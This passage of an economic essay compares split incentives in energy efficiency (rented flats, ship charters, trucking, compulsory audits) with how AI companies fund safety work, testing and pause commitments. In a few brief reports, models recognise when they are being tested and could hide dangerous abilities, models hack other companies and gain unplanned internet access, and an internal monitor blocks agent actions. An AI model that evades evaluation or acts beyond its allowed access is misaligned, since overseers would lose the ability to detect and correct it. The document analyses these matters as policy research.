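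Singhal's team compared the energy scores of 719,948 German flats advertised between 2019 and 2021. After allowing for differences such as age and location, they found that flats for rent were on average at most about 6 per cent less efficient than flats for owner-occupiers. For a typical flat, the gap added no more than about €25 a year to the tenant's heating costs. It reached 10 per cent among new flats advertised by estate agents.

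The German difference might be so small for several reasons. The scores describe whole buildings, and the owners of flats in a building decide jointly about its roof, windows and central heating, so a landlord's flat gets the same score as the owner-occupied flat next door. Private landlords disclosed a score in only a third of their rental advertisements, and if they hid the worst ones, the true difference is larger. Owner-occupiers may also invest too little, so both groups could be passing up worthwhile improvements even though landlords do not do much worse.

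Most other estimates for homes are also small. In US survey data, the economist Lucas Davis found that renters were less likely than homeowners with similar incomes to have efficient refrigerators, clothes washers and dishwashers. *The split incentives energy efficiency problem* (Melvin, 2018) estimated that landlords' underinvestment raised the bills of tenants who paid for their own energy by nearly 2 per cent. One study reviewed by Jessoe and her co-authors found that US energy bills were 0.7 per cent higher when people living in flats did not pay for heat. A Swedish study found a much larger effect. Electricity use fell by almost 25 per cent when tenants began to pay for it, and the heaviest users accounted for much of that fall.

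### Ships and trucks

The split is wider in shipping. Under a time charter, a customer hires a ship by the day and pays for its fuel. The owner of an efficient ship can therefore profit from its efficiency only by charging a higher daily rate. Adland and his co-authors measured this premium in more than 9,100 charters of large dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal and grain, between January 2001 and January 2016. They adjusted for the ship's age and size, the length of the contract and the going market rate.

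In normal markets, owners recovered only 14 to 27 per cent of the fuel savings through higher rates. This is a direct estimate of the ratio R/S. If a $1 million improvement saves $2,000 of fuel a day, somebody who kept the whole saving would recover the cost in about 1.4 years, but a shipowner who received 14 to 27 per cent of it would wait five to ten years. An outsider who ignored the contract would think an owner who refused the improvement was extremely impatient.

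During the shipping boom of July 2003 to September 2008, inefficient ships earned more than efficient ones. Adland and colleagues had expected the premium for efficient ships to disappear in a boom, because charterers then value speed and carrying capacity more than fuel savings.

Split incentives seem to persist even when large sums are at stake. Climate Home News' *Why ship owners see little point in greener vessels* describes a study of the largest class of dry bulk ship. In 2012, a ship with the second-best efficiency rating used about $1.5 million less fuel than one with the second-worst, and the charterer kept all of the saving. Owners of efficient ships in a smaller class got a premium of only 2 per cent of the daily rate. A co-author argued that better data on ships' actual fuel use would strengthen owners' position in negotiations.

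An owner can avoid the problem with a voyage charter, buying the fuel and charging by the tonne of cargo. This creates another split, because a slower voyage saves the owner fuel but makes the customer wait longer for the cargo. In trucking, the driver often controls fuel use while somebody else pays for the fuel. Adland and his co-authors cite a 2012 estimate by Vernon and Meier that this problem affects up to 91 per cent of the fuel used in US trucking.

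### How much of the gap this explains

Split incentives affect a much larger share of energy use than they waste. Gillingham and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that 35 per cent of US residential energy use might be subject to at least one such problem. They estimated that fully correcting the insulation problem in California would save renters who heat with gas about 605 cubic feet a year, just under 2 per cent of an average household's gas use. Renters who heat with electricity would save about 21 kilowatt-hours, or about half of one per cent of an average household's electricity use. Trucking's 91 per cent is also the share of fuel affected, so it does not show how much drivers waste.

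A little over a third of occupied US homes were rented. If correcting split incentives saved 3 per cent of energy in all of them, residential energy use would fall by only about 1 per cent. McKinsey estimated possible savings of 23 per cent for the whole economy outside transport. The two figures cover different things, but on this rough comparison split incentives in rented homes would explain about a twentieth of the gap that engineers claim. The share could be considerably larger if the true gap is much smaller, as Allcott and Greenstone think.

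The share for commercial buildings is harder to estimate. Jessoe and her co-authors calculated that correcting split incentives for the largest tenth of US commercial customers would save about 25% more energy than correcting them for all residential electricity. They extrapolated this national estimate from results for a few firms in Connecticut.

The largest estimate is for shipping. According to CE Delft's *The fuel efficiency of maritime transport*, about a quarter of the cost-effective emission cuts are out of practical reach because of split incentives, untrusted information and the cost of evaluating measures. That figure covers all three barriers, so it can't be attributed to split incentives alone.

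### Separate budgets inside a firm

A split can also arise inside one company. A maintenance department might have to buy an efficient motor from its own budget while the production department gets the lower electricity bill. If the company judges the maintenance manager by spending, the manager has a reason to buy the cheaper motor even when the company would profit from the efficient one. Gillingham and Palmer knew of no measurements of such splits. The closest evidence concerns employees who use their employer's fuel, such as the truck drivers. Adland and his co-authors also cite a Dutch study that found company cars had higher total energy use.

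Managers have remedies that a landlord and tenant lack. They can order the more efficient motor, combine the two budgets or give the maintenance department part of the saving. But someone still has to notice the problem and estimate the saving, and a company that measures only its total electricity bill may not know which department produced it.

At an AI company, the similar split would be between the product team, which loses sales when a safety test delays a launch, and the legal department, which pays for a lawsuit two years later. The company could charge the product team for the expected cost of accidents, as well as for computing. But the team would have reason to argue for a low estimate, and there may be too little data on rare accidents to prove it wrong. This is an inference from how budgets work, since the energy studies did not measure splits between departments in any organization.

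### A developer and competing deployers

An AI developer builds a model, and companies called deployers put it to use in their own products or operations. The developer is a little like the landlord, because it makes improvements that its customers benefit from. The evidence on how developers and deployers divide safety work is theoretical so far. Tsoy's model, which has one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots, has four stages:

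1. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains separately with each deployer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add, perhaps using its own customers' questions.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves the model from the last stage backwards. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells, before the developer's fee, is

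a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data that the developer uses, and k is the amount that the deployer adds. Because the developer's data fits any one deployer's task less well, the model raises n to a power ρ between 0 and 1. The number b scales the accident costs that training can reduce, β sets how quickly they fall, and a covers all other costs.

A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Competing deployers therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Suppose five travel agencies offer services that are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, about 57 cents of each extra dollar that an agency earns by cutting its own costs comes out of its rivals' profits. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident costs, and the agencies do some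 of the training themselves, their chatbots get about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise the combined profit.

That is too much only for the companies, because customers also gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. When Tsoy's formulas include this gain, the best amount in the example is about 4 per cent more than the agencies choose. Fiercer competition could push the agencies above even that level. This measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so it does not show that the agencies' products are safe enough.

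More competition does not necessarily make products safer. It reduces each agency's sales and profits, and an agency that sells less gains less from making its products safer. In Tsoy's model, deployers set lower safety targets as their number rises, but the developer has more incentive to improve safety because each improvement helps more customers.

The developer may still invest too little because it has to share the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost it $3 million and save each of five agencies $1 million, a net gain of $2 million for the industry. If bargaining gives the developer half of the agencies' savings, it gets $2.5 million in higher fees and loses $500,000. The agencies would be better off paying more between them, but each one bargains separately, after the developer has already decided how much to spend.

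The effect on safety depends on whether the deployers would do the work themselves. In Tsoy's model, deployers that do some of their own training make up for the developer's shortfall, and accidents are no more common. But five agencies then each pay for work that the developer could have done once. If the deployers leave all the training to the developer, a shortfall does make the products less safe. However, competing deployers are also willing to pay more for a safer AI model than the industry as a whole would want, so the developer could invest either less or more than the level that maximizes combined profit.

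Tsoy also finds that the developer earns more, and invests more in safety, if it charges deployers its running costs plus a subscription than if it adds its profit to the price of each use. A higher price per use raises deployers' costs and leads them to use the model less.

### Who bears the cost of an accident

In Tsoy's main model, only the deployers bear accident costs, and accidents affect the developer only through its fee. In an extension, Tsoy makes the developer liable for part of those costs. The developer then raises its fee to compensate, and safety investment and profits stay the same. Similarly, if rents fully reflected the energy bill, a landlord would choose the same boiler whether the landlord or the tenant paid that bill.

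This result depends on information that landlords and tenants often lack. In the extension, the developer and the deployer bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety work, so the developer must be able to check that the deployer does the work. Even in the main model, deployers know how much safety training the developer has done before they agree on a price. A real travel agency cannot easily inspect that training, and a short trial of the chatbot would probably miss its rarer errors.

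Charterers pay for only a small share of the benefits of fuel efficiency. If deployers paid for the same share of the benefits of safety, the developer in the example would get between $0.7 million and $1.35 million for its $3 million improvement. The share could be higher for AI, since a chatbot's common mistakes are easy to see. It could also fall when demand is strong. During the shipping boom, charterers cared more about speed and capacity than fuel, and deployers in a hurry to adopt the most capable model may care less about its safety.

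Contracts determine who first bears the costs. A liability cap limits what one party owes the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses. Suppose an agency pays a developer $200,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a chatbot error costs the agency $5 million, the agency bears at least $4.8 million, which is close to what Tsoy's main model assumes. With a full indemnity, the developer would bear the loss, and the agency might become careless, like a tenant with free heating, for example by letting the chatbot answer legal questions without a human check. To find out who ultimately pays, researchers would need to see both the contracts and the claims companies settle under them.

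Tsoy considers only routine errors. The victims of a catastrophe may have no contract with either company, so the fee would not reflect their losses. Tsoy also assumes that the deployers are alike and that none can use AI to drive its rivals out of business.

Even for routine errors, conclusions about regulation can depend on the model. Tsoy reports that in a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, which has one developer and one deployer, weak safety regulation can reduce investment in safety. This could happen if a rule requires the deployer to reach a certain level of safety and the developer does less, knowing that the deployer must make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers never reduces the developer's investment, although a very strict one may lead deployers not to use AI at all.

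Tsoy says the models' results differ because the earlier one treats safety costs more simply and does not explicitly include competition or bargaining. Laufer and colleagues' model may better fit a deployer with no close rivals, while Tsoy's may better fit the travel agencies. Data on how developers change their safety work when their customers face a new rule would help show which model is more accurate.

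## What AI companies' conduct shows about the same mechanisms

Since the start of 2025, leading AI companies have shortened some safety tests, added others, weakened public promises and held back models they could have sold. If the explanations for why firms skip energy-efficiency projects also apply to safety work, each explanation should leave a different pattern in this record.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
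|---|---|---|
| Heavy discounting | Companies pay for misuse filters and reliability before research with late returns | They make other investments that take years to pay off |
| Information failure | Spending rises once somebody shows that a danger is real | Spending stays flat after a danger comes to light |
| A race between firms | Companies cut safety work when rivals release models | A company holds back while its rivals go ahead |
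| Hidden cost of delay | Companies skip the slowest tests first, even cheap ones | They keep slow tests and drop quick ones |

Some of these mechanisms are hard to tell apart. Delay is expensive largely because of rivals, so a company that cuts a slow test may be racing, short of staff or both. Timing could separate the two, because racing companies should hurry most when a competitor is about to launch. Heavy discounting can also look like an externality, since the harms furthest in the future, such as people losing control of a model, would fall mostly on people outside the company.

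### Staff, computing power and money

Few companies disclose how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, and for the July 2026 edition the institute asked them how many technical staff their safety research teams had. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and four companies did not return the survey. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, but departures alone don't show how many safety researchers a company has, because it may also have hired others.

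Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says the company called this estimate conservative because it leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing that runs its safety filters. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model.

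The 6 per cent figure covers only Anthropic, for one week, and can't show whether the company spends too little, just as a factory's total insulation bill can't show whether it turned down a good project. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the next 1 per cent would have achieved. The figure would be more useful as part of a series. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, so other developers could publish the same share and outsiders could check it.

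An earlier promise by OpenAI shows why a verified figure would be useful. In 2023 the company pledged to give its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

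A shortage of cash would not explain a decision by Anthropic to skip the $2 million test in the earlier invented example. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. The test would use about one part in 65,000 of the money on hand.

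### Quick returns and late returns

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade each company in six areas. Two of the areas roughly correspond to safety work that pays off early and safety work that pays off late. "Current harms" covers matters such as safety benchmark scores, user privacy and incident handling. "Existential safety" covers plans, monitoring and research meant to keep much more capable models under human control.

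| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D− | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies did worse on existential safety, and the other two failed both categories. Heavy discounting predicts this pattern. But the grades measure quality against an absolute standard, and nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable model, so a company could spend heavily on the problem and still get a D.

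The graders' views matter too, because the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and several of the graders share its concerns (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because customers can build in the safety controls they need. The grades also rest largely on what companies publish. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall and were among the companies that did not return the survey.

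The little evidence on spending is consistent with the grades. The safety team that Z.ai described works on immediate product safety, such as filters and stopping users from talking a model out of its rules. Inside the company, Anthropic runs an automatic monitor that checks the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) before they take effect. IT之家 reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, which comes to over 21,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and staff review about 50 of them. If an agent deleted important files, the harm would fall first on Anthropic, and immediately, so even a company that cared only about this month's profits would have reason to pay for such a monitor.

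Companies that use AI also seem to deal first with mistakes that reach their own customers. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, about half of the respondents whose organisations used AI reported at least one bad consequence, and nearly a third reported harm from inaccurate output. Inaccuracy was also among the risks that organisations most often tried to reduce. A travel agency, for example, hears about a wrong answer within days, and its contract with the developer may settle who pays for it. The survey therefore fits heavy discounting, but it fits self-interest and good information equally well.

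Heavy discounting is hard to reconcile with the rest of the companies' budgets. A firm that used the audited factories' rate of 80 per cent would be unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power that takes years to build and pay off. Short careers are not an obvious explanation at Anthropic either, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders will largely control the company indefinitely. So if Anthropic does neglect research with late returns, the more likely reason is specific to safety, such as the benefits going to competitors and the public.

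Some companies do fund such research. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed teams that study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A company with the factories' discount rate would almost never fund these teams for their distant benefits alone, but the teams may also bring earlier benefits by attracting researchers or finding faults in current products.

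The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. A foundation can pay for benefits to strangers without expecting a financial return, so its giving is weak evidence of the returns OpenAI requires when it spends its own money.

### Tests that delay a launch

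In the invented example, three weeks of delay cost more than the test itself. If real companies face similar costs, we would expect them to allow little time for outside testing. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside tester had to a model before its release. Two companies answered "more than two weeks" although "more than three" was also an option, so the longest access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks.

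*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in the Financial Times in April 2025, reported that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days for safety tests, compared with months for earlier models. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to find a faster method.

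Companies can also avoid delay by using a model while tests continue. OpenAI told the institute that it had made the model broadly available to its own staff before outside testers finished. Another company in the survey had waited for its outside testers. Staff use is valuable to a developer because the model can help write code and run experiments. But it also exposes the company to some of the dangers that the tests look for, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess those dangers first.

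Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last round of safety tests and the release. Repeating every test after a small change would have delayed the launch again, and the second round would probably have found little. In Allcott and Greenstone's model, the second round would have had the same hidden cost ξ as the first but almost none of the saving S. Outsiders had to take the company's word that the changes were minor, and the summary published with the model did not mention them.

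One omission in the survey shows a company matching its testing to the danger. Some developers train a model further on a dangerous task to find out how capable a determined misuser could make it. OpenAI ran this test, in biology and hacking, for gpt-oss, whose weights it published. For GPT-5.5, it instead tested a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because it judged that test appropriate for a model that people can use only through OpenAI's own service.

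The value of waiting predicts this pattern. OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5.5 or add a filter to it, but it can't recall copies of gpt-oss, so it had more reason to learn the worst that gpt-oss could do before releasing it. An outsider who saw only that OpenAI skipped the test might have taken that for neglect.

Late safety reports are harder to explain by the cost of delay. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, a lag that TechCrunch described in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). In April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. If a company has finished its tests, writing up the results need not delay a launch. The only people who could write the report may have been busy testing the next model, which would be a hidden cost, or the tests may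 have been unfinished, and outsiders cannot tell which from the missing report.

Testing may also have become less useful. In the latest *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. A company that expects its tests to miss more has less reason to wait for the results, even if it takes its own future losses seriously. It also has more reason to develop better tests, but the benefits of that research would come late and rivals would share them.

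### Competition and promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified danger limits. The Future of Life Institute found that all four had since weakened or dropped those promises, and that some now make their caution depend on what rivals do.

On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing for investors, the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to develop better AI. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it would give up for safety. Investors might expect that from a company that wants their money, but a securities filing deserves more weight than a blog post because a company can face legal action for misleading investors.

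In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its measurements, including how it divides its computing power, would shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. This is a direct statement of the racing explanation. The post gives no estimate of how much more of Anthropic's computing power would go to safety.

A cautious company risks losing customers during a delay, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and it can also suffer from its rivals' accidents. Trout points out that an AI accident as notorious as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage every AI company's reputation. A careful developer therefore keeps only part of the benefit of its own care, because its rivals benefit too. This gives companies a reason to want common rules, but it also gives each one a reason to leave the work of protecting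 the industry's reputation to the others.

Many of the people involved say they want such rules. The Decoder quotes a report in which Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. These people know the dangers better than most, so if they still think their companies need outside help to slow down, ignorance of the dangers is unlikely to be the main obstacle to slowing down.

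However, a company that wants to keep going can still make statements like these. It can blame its rivals and promise to stop when they do, and it gives up nothing if they never stop. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' proposals leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide.

More specifically, if AI companies are in a race, they should cut safety work when a rival launches a model. Testing this would require comparing the dates of rivals' launches with the length of each company's tests or the share of its computing used for safety each week. The report on OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 is one case, and its sources gave competition as the reason. A year of Anthropic's weekly figures would be much better evidence.

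A race also doesn't explain the differences between companies. Of the eight the institute had graded in the previous edition, Meta improved, four got worse and three kept the same grade. All eight compete for customers and staff, so something else, perhaps management or local law, must have made some more careful than others. The grades are a rough measure, though, and a company's grade could fall just because a reviewer had lost patience with it.

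### Dangers that came to light

Just as a manager learns about a saving from an energy audit, an AI company might learn about a danger from a test result, an accident or a lawsuit. If companies had been neglecting the danger because they did not know about it, any of these should lead them to do more safety work.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help a novice make a biological weapon. The companies acted without proof of the danger, which is more than the information explanation requires. That year, 12 companies also published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and publishing a document does not show that a company has spent money on safety.

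Accidents have also led to new safety work. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it flattered users too readily. The company later added tests of whole conversations for problems involving mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, because some problems appear only in long exchanges. It runs these tests before each launch and has set aside $2 million for outside research on the subject.

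OpenAI was also facing wrongful-death suits from families who said its chatbot had encouraged or affirmed suicidal behaviour. A lawsuit gives a company information about a harm and makes the harm more expensive for the company, so in the model it may raise the weight γ, the saving S or both. The new tests are therefore consistent with an information failure, but also with a company that had known about the danger and began to act when families sued. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a danger that became widely known but that nobody could sue over.

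Evidence of danger has not always made AI companies more careful. They weakened their promises to pause while their models were becoming much better at hacking. If ignorance of the risks had been the main problem, better evidence should have led to firmer promises. A company might reply that it now spends more on safety and promises less, but the published figures are too sparse to check this.

### Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's pause

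In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The Future of Life Institute, citing Carlini and colleagues, reports that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that some runs cost less than $50. The research group Epoch AI confirmed part of this in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reports a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

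If AI companies were in a race, we would expect Anthropic to have sold the model to everyone. But a company seven months ahead of the trend loses less by waiting. Anthropic also released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The case fits the information explanation, since the company acted on what it had learned about the danger. It is weak evidence about patience, because attacks could have begun within weeks. Even at the factories' discount rate of 80 per cent a year, a dollar of harm a month away counts as 95 cents today.

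Anthropic may also have expected the government to intervene. Within days of the June launch, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend its new model, Claude Fable 5, on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. The government sought both restrictions, so neither is evidence of voluntary restraint. But a company that foresaw such an order would have had a commercial reason to be careful, because part of the harm to others would already have become a cost to the company.

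Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some of its model's ability instead of delaying the model's release. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That was about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, so it could not rely on a filter of its own to block misuse.

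Little of the benefit goes to Moonshot, since most victims of a cyberattack would have no connection with the company. An investment inefficiency can't explain why a firm would pay for safety that mainly helps strangers. Moonshot may care about them, or it may fear regulators and bad publicity. The sacrifice may also have done little commercial harm. A month after the company published the weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all models with public weights on an independent index of ability, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). So the case is weak evidence against a race. The scores also don't show how many attacks the change prevented, because a model at 81 per cent could still help an attacker.

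OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. In the spring, by its own account, outside testers had finished testing a model only after staff were already using it. The new review addresses part of that problem, but it is done by the company rather than by outside testers.

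The pause is the clearest evidence against a simple race, because OpenAI gave up 11 days while its competitors could carry on. It fits the information explanation well because OpenAI acted soon after an incident. OpenAI's models had also hacked other companies that summer, and Transformer quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". But a model with unplanned internet access could also damage OpenAI's own systems and reputation, so a selfish company with good foresight would have stopped too. OpenAI would have stopped even if it discounted the future heavily, because the damage could have come the next day.

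Most of what is known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, and Epoch AI's review of Mythos is the main outside check. In all three cases, the company was responding to a specific, near-term danger. These cases don't show whether a company would give up 11 days of training, or a sixth of a model's improvement, to prevent a harm ten years away.

### No audit file for refused safety work

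AI safety has no public record like the US factory audit files. Such a record would have to list each test or control that a company's own specialists or outside testers had recommended, the delay it was expected to cause, the harm it was meant to prevent and what the company decided. The rejected recommendations would be the most important entries, and companies have the least reason to publish them.

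Outsiders with good access still cannot report everything they see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gives its main conclusions but explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Competition may therefore keep the public from seeing evidence of how much it affects safety.

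Companies also control much of what they publish about outside tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they had the final say over the contents of their own model reports. OpenAI added that some testers had published independently and that some government testers preferred to keep their full findings private. Energy auditors, by contrast, recorded their recommendations whether or not the factory liked them.

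Better records may become available. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could find out which tests the company considered and rejected and, if Anthropic allows it, publish what they find. The outside auditors that six US companies have agreed to hire could do the same if their job includes it.

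The Michigan researchers used gas and electricity meters to measure what the efficiency work achieved, but even a complete list of AI companies' decisions would not show what their safety work achieved. Nobody has measured the return on a safety evaluation. The biological tests of 2025 come closest to showing one, because they led companies to add safeguards that they might otherwise have left out. To calculate the return, a researcher would have to know how many people would have tried to misuse the models, how many would have succeeded without the safeguards, and how much harm they would have done.

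## Audits, labels and disclosure rules

Governments have tried for decades to close the energy efficiency gap with better information. They make companies commission energy audits, publish their energy use or prove that a product qualifies for an efficiency label. Most of the new rules for advanced AI also rely on information, and some of the energy policies have run long enough that researchers have been able to measure their effects.

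In Allcott and Greenstone's model, an audit can raise γ, the weight a firm gives to future savings, if the firm did not know what a measure was worth. The audit does not change the hidden cost ξ. Publishing the results can also raise S, the saving, because customers, lenders and regulators may treat the firm differently once they see them.

### Compulsory energy audits

Large companies in the European Union have had to commission energy audits since the mid-2010s. A 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive ties the duty to how much energy a company uses. According to the German research organisation adelphi, a company that uses more than 10 terajoules a year (about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours) must have an audit every four years. A company that uses more than 85 terajoules must run an energy management system, a permanent procedure for tracking and reducing its energy use. Companies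 must also publish an action plan based on the audit and report how much of it they carry out.

The directive lets companies decide whether to invest. By adelphi's count, four member states require large energy users to carry out efficiency measures, and Germany had a temporary rule of this kind until 2024.

Firms ignore much of the advice they get from audits when they are free to do so. Burgault and Matußek, in *Energy efficiency in companies*, surveyed 31 manufacturers in five EU countries. Auditors had advised 13 of them to improve the heating or cooling in their production processes, and five had done so. Eleven said their investment decisions did not depend on audits at all, although only 21 of the 31 had had one. The auditors mostly dealt with energy managers and technical staff, while the board usually made the decision.

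Britain's version of the duty is the Energy Savings Opportunity Scheme (ESOS), which began in 2014. It covers companies with more than 250 employees, and smaller ones with a large enough turnover and balance sheet. Every four years, an auditor must analyse the company's energy use and recommend every cost-effective measure, with its costs and benefits. Until 2023, the company did not have to do anything further with the report.

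DESNZ's *The Energy Savings Opportunity Scheme Regulations 2014* (2025), a review by Britain's energy department, cites an earlier evaluation of the scheme (ESOS). About 90 per cent of organisations had planned or carried out at least one energy-saving measure, but they attributed only 6 per cent of the measures directly to ESOS and 38 per cent at least partly to it. By their own account, they would have taken about six in ten of the measures anyway. The Behavioural Insights Team (2022), which designed a clearer template for auditors' recommendations, noted that many firms regarded the scheme purely as a compliance exercise.

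Those percentages depend on what managers remembered and chose to credit. The evaluators considered a comparison with firms outside the scheme, but every large organisation had to comply, so there was no natural comparison group. Firms can also misreport whether they adopted a measure. Perkins and Maxwell's *Energy audit impacts delivering sustained savings* examines a voluntary New York programme whose clients adopted 65 per cent of the recommended savings. They sent engineers to check 151 measures that clients had described by telephone. The clients had misreported 47 of them, and all but four of the corrections lowered the adoption rate.

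In 2023 Britain added action plans to its energy audit scheme. A company now has to state which measures it intends to take, a director has to approve the plan, and the Environment Agency publishes it. A company may submit a plan to do nothing. By February 2025, 7,145 corporate groups had confirmed that the scheme applied to them, and 5,403 had submitted a plan. Of those plans, 4,716 contained at least one action. About a third of the groups had either planned no action or submitted no plan.

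The audits had found savings of 47 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which DESNZ puts at a little over 5 per cent of the participants' energy use. That is far less than the 23 per cent McKinsey estimated for the United States outside transport. The figures cover different countries and years, and British firms may already have taken the easiest measures. Even so, auditors who visit sites and cost each measure seem to find less than analysts who model a whole economy. DESNZ calculated that firms would need to achieve only about 15 per cent of the identified savings to match the scheme's original target.

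It is still uncertain whether the plans changed what firms do. When DESNZ wrote its review, it had no data on the energy that the planned actions had saved. The first progress updates have since arrived, and the Environment Agency's *ESOS Newsletter* (2026) reports that over 86 per cent of participants have complied with the reporting duties, though this figure doesn't show whether they carried out their plans. The published data also record whether a firm has carried out each measure and whether it did so because of some other scheme, so researchers can start to calculate the share of planned measures that firms carried out.

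The penalties are mild. The law firm Linklaters advised clients that a company faces no consequences if its savings differ from its estimates, and that missing a plan would only put its name on a published list. The Environment Agency now warns that it may take enforcement action against companies that submit nothing. The UK government consulted in 2021 on requiring firms to act on audit recommendations, but only required them to report.

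A change in July 2026 is more relevant to AI safety because firms must now tell the regulator which of their planned actions they did not carry out, and why (Energy Advice Hub, 2026). The government will keep these answers private because they are commercially sensitive. The AI industry has no similar record of refused safety work, and companies object to publishing one. A regulator could address that objection by collecting each safety recommendation that a developer rejected, with the reason, and publishing only totals.

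### Disclosure and the electricity meter

Since April 2019, the Streamlined Energy and Carbon Reporting (SECR) rules have also required large British companies to publish their energy use, emissions and any steps they took that year to save energy. The figures appear in the annual report, which the directors sign. The rules do not require companies to save energy.

DESNZ's *The Companies (Directors’ Report) and Limited Liability Partnerships (Energy and Carbon Report)* (2026) describes an evaluation that used meter readings to compare firms covered by the reporting rules with uncovered firms, weighted so that the two groups' energy use had followed the same trend before 2019. The rules appeared to cut electricity and gas use by about 4.5 per cent in 2020 and 6.2 per cent in 2021, but the effect in 2022 was unclear. More cautious estimates, with only a 10 per cent chance that the true figure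 was lower, were 1.5 per cent in 2020 and 2.2 per cent in 2021.

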